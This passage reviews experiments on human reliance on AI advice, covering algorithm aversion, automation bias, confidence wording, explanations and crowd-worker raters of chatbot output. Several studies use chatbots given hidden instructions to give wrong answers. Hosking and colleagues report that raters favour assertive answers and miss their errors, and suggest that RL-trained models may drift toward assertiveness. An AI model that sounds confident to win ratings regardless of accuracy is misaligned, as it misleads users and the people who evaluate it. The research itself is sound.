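Another weakness of the 2015 design is that the groups differed in whether they saw the model perform, not in how many mistakes they saw. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of mistakes directly. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

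More errors therefore reduced use, but only modestly. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may reasonably have expected a lower success rate than the one they had seen. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people.

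Anthis and colleagues had also expected mistakes on simple diagrams to lower bids more than mistakes on complicated ones. Earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy. But average bids were $0.23 after mistakes on simple diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of mistake were equally easy to see because the failed diagram appeared on the screen beside the description.

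### Letting people change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could use the model's forecasts only unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did.

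In a later study of 816 people, participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could change nothing, 71% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. Most people did not use the full adjustment allowed. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

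Using the model more did not always make people more accurate. In a study of 1,040 people, 77% chose the model when they could overrule half of its airline forecasts, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. But the first group's forecasts were no more accurate overall, partly because some people made large changes that were wrong. Limiting people to small changes worked better because it kept their forecasts close to those of a model that was more accurate than they were.

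In a last study, people got practice and feedback before they chose a method for a second round. Those who had been able to modify the algorithm's forecasts were more satisfied and did not lose confidence in the algorithm after it made mistakes. Raters who can edit an AI's answer may likewise forgive its errors more readily than raters who can only accept or reject it, though none of the participants were raters.

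Later studies have mostly confirmed that people use an algorithm more when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and again found that people chose the model more often when they could adjust it. Some participants also saw graphs of how weather and time of day affected the model's predictions, but the graphs had no reliable effect on their choice. Of the 68 people who forecast better than the model, 67 had been able to see its predictions. Some people found and corrected the model's errors, so departing from an algorithm's advice is not always a sign of aversion.

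Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, repeated the original experiment on two online recruitment platforms. They only partly confirmed its result and raised concerns about its reproducibility. They also let people control how the model was built. Aversion fell when people chose the training algorithm, but not when they chose which facts the model used. Giving people control over both the model and its forecasts reduced aversion no more than giving them control over one.

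Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average standardised difference was 0.23, which is conventionally considered small. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The team recommends further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

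These interventions help when the algorithm is better than the person and the aim is to get the person to use it. They help less when someone has to judge a particular answer. Telling people that many others found a chatbot useful will make its wrong answers more persuasive as well as its right ones.

### Following wrong answers

Early research on automation bias came from aviation and from tasks that involve monitoring a system for faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in these settings made errors of both omission and commission. People may make these errors because they miss the signs that something is wrong or think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

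A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes people's failure to catch an automated aid's mistakes to limited attention. People with a reliable aid turn their attention to other things, and they are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

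Kahn and colleagues also measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in a single task. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The 236 cadets at the US Military Academy relied on the algorithm more appropriately than the 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers from one course and differed from the public in many other ways.

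In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied automation bias with a chatbot, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

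The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. A better measure is the comparison with people who worked alone, who got 46% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Its wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, and presumably by more among the people who opened the chat.

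Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose, though it should have if people had been noticing the errors.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. People followed about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers with or without the limit, but the limit made them worse at the puzzles. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those without the limit solved 20% of the puzzles it got wrong, and those with the limit solved 12%.

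The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would help. Some of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The rest received neither. The results were as follows:

| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer | 20% | 42% |
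| Followed the chatbot's right answer | 88% | 92% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Correct on a question without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

People rejected twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. In the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants faced an all-or-nothing choice and gave up on the model altogether. Shaw and Nave's participants could decide question by question, as a rater does.

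Even with money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. The last two rows of the table are less encouraging than Shaw and Nave suggest, because the incentive improved people's unaided reasoning by more than it improved their answers when the chatbot was wrong. People scored 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than alone when they had no incentive, and 19 points lower when they had one. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm from wrong advice shrank. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback.

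The participants' trust may also have been reasonable at the start. Chatbots usually get puzzles like these right, and nobody had told participants that this one had hidden instructions to fail. Trust was harder to justify for the participants who received feedback, because they could see that something was going wrong.

### How easily people can detect the error

The two sets of results look contradictory because participants had different information. Dietvorst and colleagues showed every forecast beside the true result, so participants could not miss an error. Shaw and Nave's participants saw an answer and an explanation, and had to find the error themselves. People penalize an algorithm for errors they notice and accept its wrong answers otherwise, so which of the two biases appears depends largely on how easily they can detect an error.

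The same person can be biased both for and against the same system. People notice an alarm that goes off for no reason, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists false alarms as a common reason why people stop using automation. When a fault sets off no alarm, people have no reason to look for it, so they keep trusting a system that is missing faults.

The effect on a system's reputation is easy to calculate. If people never mistake a right answer for a wrong one, then

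apparent error rate = actual error rate × detection rate

Suppose one system gives wrong answers 20% of the time and people notice a quarter of them, while another is wrong 10% of the time and people notice every error. The first will seem to be wrong 5% of the time and the second 10%. People who judge only by the errors they notice will prefer the first system, even though it is wrong twice as often.

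Whether people notice a mistake depends on how much effort checking takes, as well as on whether they can check at all. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two prices, yet people still get such puzzles wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that fits this account. Explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. Language models' mistakes are harder to notice because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the models state false claims as fluently as true ones.

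The evidence for this account is indirect, because Dietvorst's experiments and Shaw and Nave's differed in the task, the type of adviser and the choice people faced, as well as in how visible the errors were. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers from the same system and vary only how hard the errors were to find.

If the account is right, raters will penalise a chatbot heavily for a misspelt name or an obvious arithmetic error, but accept a plausible, wrong diagnosis of a faulty program. Shaw and Nave's feedback told people after each question whether they had been right. Raters comparing two responses ordinarily get no such feedback, so they can't learn from the errors they miss.

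## Experiments on how confident the advice sounds

When people can't find the error in an answer and nobody points it out, the easiest way to judge the answer is by how confident it sounds. Experiments with chatbots show that people follow expressions of confidence closely, but also treat answers as confident even when they aren't worded that way.

### How an answer shows confidence

The most explicit sign of confidence is a number, such as "80% confident", shown beside the answer. Chatbots more often use words. Linguists call these words epistemic markers and divide them into strengtheners ("I'm certain it's...") and weakeners, or hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). Many answers are plain statements with no marker, such as "It's Nouakchott." Length, fluency and a supporting explanation can also make an answer more convincing, though they are not claims about how likely it is to be right.

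Developers can check whether numbers and markers are calibrated. This is harder for a plain statement, because nobody has specified how much confidence it should express.

### A trivia game

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people to play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The team chose hard questions about the capitals of countries so that few players would know the answers. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening was emphatic, 86% when it was plain and 10% when it was hedged.

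A plain statement therefore worked almost as well as "I'm certain", and chatbots mostly made plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 without asking about confidence, only about 5% of the answers contained any marker. Users would probably have read nearly all the others as confident, whether right or wrong. However, the players saw only the opening words, so the markers may matter less when people can read a whole answer.

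In three further experiments, each with 25 new people, players saw Marvin's full answers to 50 questions and learned after each decision whether it had been a good one. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, then

expected score from relying = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so relying on Marvin pays whenever p is above one half. Half of all the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would have finished with zero, as would a player who never did.

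In the calibrated version, emphatic answers were right and hedged answers were wrong. Players learned this quickly and made the right decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 questions, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". Players relied on 73% of these answers. The confidence markers were accurate for the remaining 30 questions, but players made the right decision on only 86% of them. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 questions. Players at first made fewer right decisions than in the overconfident version (66% compared with 76%), but then recovered and reached 98%.

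The 73% figure makes the players look more gullible than they were. About two-thirds of the emphatic answers in the first 20 questions were right, so relying on one gained about a third of a point on average. A player who had only the wording to judge by should have relied on all of them. Someone who always followed the markers would have decided correctly on 15 of the 20 questions (75%), about as often as the players did. Guo and colleagues' objection to counting over-reliance case by case applies here too.

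The lasting loss seems to have come mostly from too little trust. Players in the overconfident version relied on only 9% of hedged answers, so they probably made most of their later mistakes by rejecting emphatic answers that were right. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also gave up on a good model after seeing it err, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that overconfident chatbots could cause lasting algorithm aversion. Some of the players' caution was reasonable, since nobody told them that Marvin had improved.

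The samples were small, and the points had no effect on players' pay. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This may have removed some of the players whom the overconfident answers misled most, in which case the results understate the harm.

### The same markers in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) adapted the first version of the game for bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language pair. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of the reply. Because the same people played in both languages, differences between players can't explain differences between the languages. Players relied on plain openings even more than on emphatic ones,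 which supports the earlier finding with a larger sample.

The team also measured how often models were wrong when they answered multiple-choice questions emphatically. They combined the two results in a single measure:

over-reliance risk = reliance on emphatic answers × share of emphatic answers that are wrong

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o were as follows:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
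|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on emphatic answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Emphatic answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

For a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the risk ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong emphatic answers. This holds in a game where they never see the answer, but is less likely when they can check it.

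GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, which should have protected Japanese speakers from relying on it too much. But these speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are more common in Japanese and so weaker warnings. If raters react the same way, a developer who collects preferences in several languages can't assume a hedge will count against an answer equally in all of them.

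### What hedges prevent and what they cost

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in complete answers that people could check. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. One group worked without AI. Three other groups saw answers from a fictional search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. One of the three saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The team added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

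| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |

First-person hedges clearly made people more accurate overall, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better overall than those without AI, and far worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so the comparison would be more favourable to a more accurate AI.

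The table does not show that hedges also led people to reject more right answers. In comparisons within the same group, an impersonal hedge made people 15 percentage points more likely than no hedge to be correct when the AI was wrong, but 12 points less likely when it was right. For a first-person hedge, the gain was 8 points and the loss 3 or 4. These figures imply that an impersonal hedge improves decisions only if at least about 44% of the answers that carry it are wrong, and a first-person hedge only if at least about 30% are. The thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why hedging every answer would be a mistake.

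First-person hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the group shown first-person hedges were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. People shown impersonal hedges did not improve in this way. They more often attributed the AI's uncertainty to a hard question or conflicting information, while those shown first-person hedges more often attributed it to the AI's limits.

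People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, with an average score of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. If raters react the same way, they will give lower ratings to the style of answer that made people most accurate. Zhou and colleagues did find a bias against hedges in preference datasets.

### What models know and what readers can tell

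Hedges would do less harm if models used them mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong. Models have some of the information needed to do this, because they assign a probability to each possible answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that each answer was right. The 301 participants, across two experiments, saw only the question and the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o provided the answers to either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions.

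The team first measured calibration. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, compared average confidence with the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the differences:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of the answers are right, the calibration error for that group is 30 points. For all three models, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

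The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Discrimination is closer than calibration to what a rater needs when comparing two answers.

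In the second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer or the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

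Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" for a low probability and "sure" for a high one. People's calibration and discrimination were both better in these cases than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, because no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its probabilities. People who used one might trust its hedges more, or learn to use them better.

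The team had also chosen questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to chatbots doing better would have expected too much, which may explain some of the calibration error but is less likely to explain the poor discrimination. People's own knowledge didn't help much either. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model's answer had been right 39% of the time.

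### Explanations that persuade

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, even though an explanation might help people find errors by giving them something to check. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong answers.

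People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the team had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions may have been responsible. Participants rated answers as better justified when the answers came with an explanation, sources or both. A rater with the same preference would reward explanations even for wrong answers.

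Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked at people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, of which four were wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The published results imply the following acceptance rates:

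| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning and one-sided explanations both increased acceptance of right answers by more than acceptance of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that these persuade people without informing them. But only the arguments for and against made people noticeably less likely to accept wrong answers. People who saw these arguments judged 60% of answers correctly, as did those who saw the full reasoning, compared with 54% for those who saw only the answer. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so some of these differences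 may be due to chance.

Confidence may have less influence when people have something specific to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Numbers, highlights and warnings

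Showing an AI's certainty as a number can change how confident people feel without making them more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but it was clear even though average confidence was already high. Participants' confidence did not reliably differ by whether the AI explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation.

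A single confidence score also can't show that a model may be sure of one part of an answer and unsure of another. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on the words the model was least sure of.

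None of the three displays made people more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without any display. Those who saw a score for each step did not agree more often, but they checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and ran fewer web searches. The scores may have made people feel that the checking had already been done.

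These results don't show that accurate uncertainty scores would fail, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods, which often produce high confidence for wrong answers. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since a model may split probability between two synonyms that express the same fact.

General warnings avoid the problem of scoring individual answers, but users can't learn from them which answers to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, tested four ways of communicating risk, and participants became less comfortable relying on a chatbot for medical questions with each one. Explaining how the technology works had no clear effect on their trust or their confidence about when to rely on it.

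### Learning to correct for overconfidence

People can learn to discount an overconfident adviser if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of moving dots in two colours, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but its confidence scores were well centred in one, too high in another, too low in a third, and higher for wrong answers than for right ones in the fourth.

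Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. By the end, both groups did as well as people whose AI gave scores that were neither too high nor too low. Reversed scores, where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, were much harder to learn. Average accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people were still at or below 60% in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

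Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's belief that the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone who takes the score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. On average, people began with a positive b, and believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. After each round they adjusted their trust:

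new b = old b + learning rate × (g − v)

where g is 1 if the AI turned out to be right and 0 if it was wrong. They adjusted w in a similar way.

People recovered fully in the dot experiment, while the loss in the trivia game lasted, but the trivia players had a harder problem. Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI still gave higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, so people could raise the score they required to about 75%. Marvin's emphatic wrong answers sounded just like its emphatic right ones, so no stricter standard would have separated them. Marvin also changed its behaviour after 20 questions, while the AI in the dot experiment kept the same pattern throughout. Chatbots that use a few stock phrases are more like Marvin, and they also change with each new version.

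In both experiments, people learned because someone told them whether the AI had been right. Raters usually get no such feedback, so they may judge thousands of answers and still give an overconfident style as much credit as they did at the start.

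## Experiments with the people who rate and correct AI output

Few of the participants described so far did the work of raters. Other researchers have asked people to correct an AI's output, score its answers or choose between two of them. Nearly all of these raters were crowd workers, recruited through online marketplaces for small paid tasks. They made many of the same errors as people in advice experiments, though one bias did not appear where it might have been expected.

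### Correcting an AI's readings

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

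The team randomly assigned participants to eight groups in a 2×2×2 design, which independently varied three conditions with two versions of each. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest could just mark it as wrong. The AI's first three readings were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

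Everyone then saw the same seven tables, and only these counted towards the results. Four of the AI's seven readings were wrong. Beck and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake:

overcorrection = correct readings marked as wrong ÷ all correct readings

undercorrection = wrong readings marked as correct ÷ all wrong readings

The detection rate, which is one minus the undercorrection rate, depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One reading was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

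People did not seem to sense when a reading was wrong. They spent about as long on tables with a wrong reading (54 seconds) as on tables with a correct one (55 seconds). They judged about 67% of the readings correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every reading.

Having to type in the right figure made people reject fewer readings, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall, they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when the team adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra work still matters for training data because missed errors, unlike false alarms, don't prompt another look at the figure.

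Three early errors did not change how people handled the remaining tables. This is surprising because people in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues abandoned a model after seeing it err. But those people saw each forecast beside the true result, while Beck's participants had to find the errors themselves. Beck's participants also judged each reading separately and never had to decide whether to rely on the AI as a whole. Beck and colleagues suggest that their participants either arrived with firm views of AI or assessed each table afresh.

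The bonus did not help either. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people rejected twice as many of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received both money and feedback. Beck's participants received no comparable feedback, so the feedback may have been what helped in the earlier experiment. The £0.75 bonus may also have been too small, especially for people who didn't expect to finish in the top tenth. Nor could it give anyone the knowledge needed for the hardest tables.

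Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI readings. Some people would have misread these tables on their own, so the experiment shows how many errors remained after checking but not how many of them the AI's suggestions caused.

### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Beck and colleagues also compared people with different attitudes to AI. A week before the main task, they had asked 3,187 people six questions about AI and automation. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct readings. The pattern remained after the team adjusted for demographics and time spent, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

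Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey, because fewer of those surveyed came back than the team expected. The team also measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy, such as how much they know about AI. The experiment therefore can't show that making raters more sceptical would make them more accurate.

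The sceptics also had an advantage because most of the readings were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors but rejects 30% of correct readings, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 20%. If four in seven readings are wrong, the sceptic is right 73% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 79%. The second error rate is closer to what a developer would want from a system used to label data, though the developer would still have to decide whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

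Who volunteers for rating work may therefore affect the data. Beck and colleagues consider the participants who had not taken the survey typical of the people a project would ordinarily recruit, and these participants performed much like the survey respondents who were more favourable to AI. They also warn that AI researchers, who probably think well of AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

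### Confident answers and overlooked errors

Chatbot raters more often judge a whole answer than a single figure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well a single score captures the errors in an answer. They collected product descriptions, news summaries and replies to "how to" questions, written by four language models and by people. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

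The team then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information the user supplied) lowered it much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

Raters may care about facts even though factual errors had little weight in the overall scores. The people who gave those scores may not have noticed the errors that the other group marked. Raters also agreed less often about factual errors than about refusals, and an unreliable measure of errors tends to make their effect look smaller than it is. Whatever the reason, a reward model fitted to these scores would learn to avoid refusals more strongly than false statements.

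A second experiment varied the tone of the answers. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors as before, and the three researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found these shares of answers with errors:

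| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd workers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Authoritative answers seemed the most accurate to the crowd workers and cautious ones the least, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. If every error the workers reported was real, they caught about 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. The gap between apparent and actual error rates therefore depends on an answer's tone as well as on how hard it is to check.

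Raters also missed inconsistencies, which they could have found by comparing the answer with the text in the user's request. For factual errors, the instructions told them to check Wikipedia or Google. Raters were able to find these errors, but checking took effort, whereas some of Beck's participants may have been unable to find the rule-based errors.

The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look in the table. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each of the five sets of instructions, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from only a few errors. They also knew what they were testing. The gap between their figures and the crowd workers' is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

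Crowd workers also preferred the assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this preference may be justified, since assertiveness is appropriate when an answer is good. The instruction to be cautious also changed the content of the answers, which gave raters a reason besides tone to mark some of them down. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one model that was asked how to make sloe gin said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

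Another result suggests that raters' general impression of an answer can affect their judgements of particular errors, even when they are asked about each kind of error separately. As a check on attention, the researchers sometimes showed raters a reply that a model had written for a different request. Raters rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although they were neither.

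Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that trained models had acquired the preference for assertiveness. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a model from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning on its own responses, while Command was only fine-tuned on preference scores. The two models also differed in size, training data and much else, so the researchers called the evidence preliminary. Because the models date from 2023, the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

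### Labels on everyday writing

Haverals and Martin found that people favoured literary texts labelled as human, but their human author was famous. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used plain labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated") and more ordinary writing. Crowd workers chose between a human's text and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The team collected 16,200 judgements, and the share that favoured the text a human had really written was as follows:

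| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More readable encyclopedia introduction | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Better summary of a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| More persuasive argument | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The difference between correct and swapped labels was 32 to 37 percentage points, compared with 13.7 in Haverals and Martin's study. Plain labels are therefore enough to produce a large bias, though the two studies differ too much to show why it was larger here. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers whose past approval rate was only just above 80%, and less careful raters may have relied on the label instead of reading closely.

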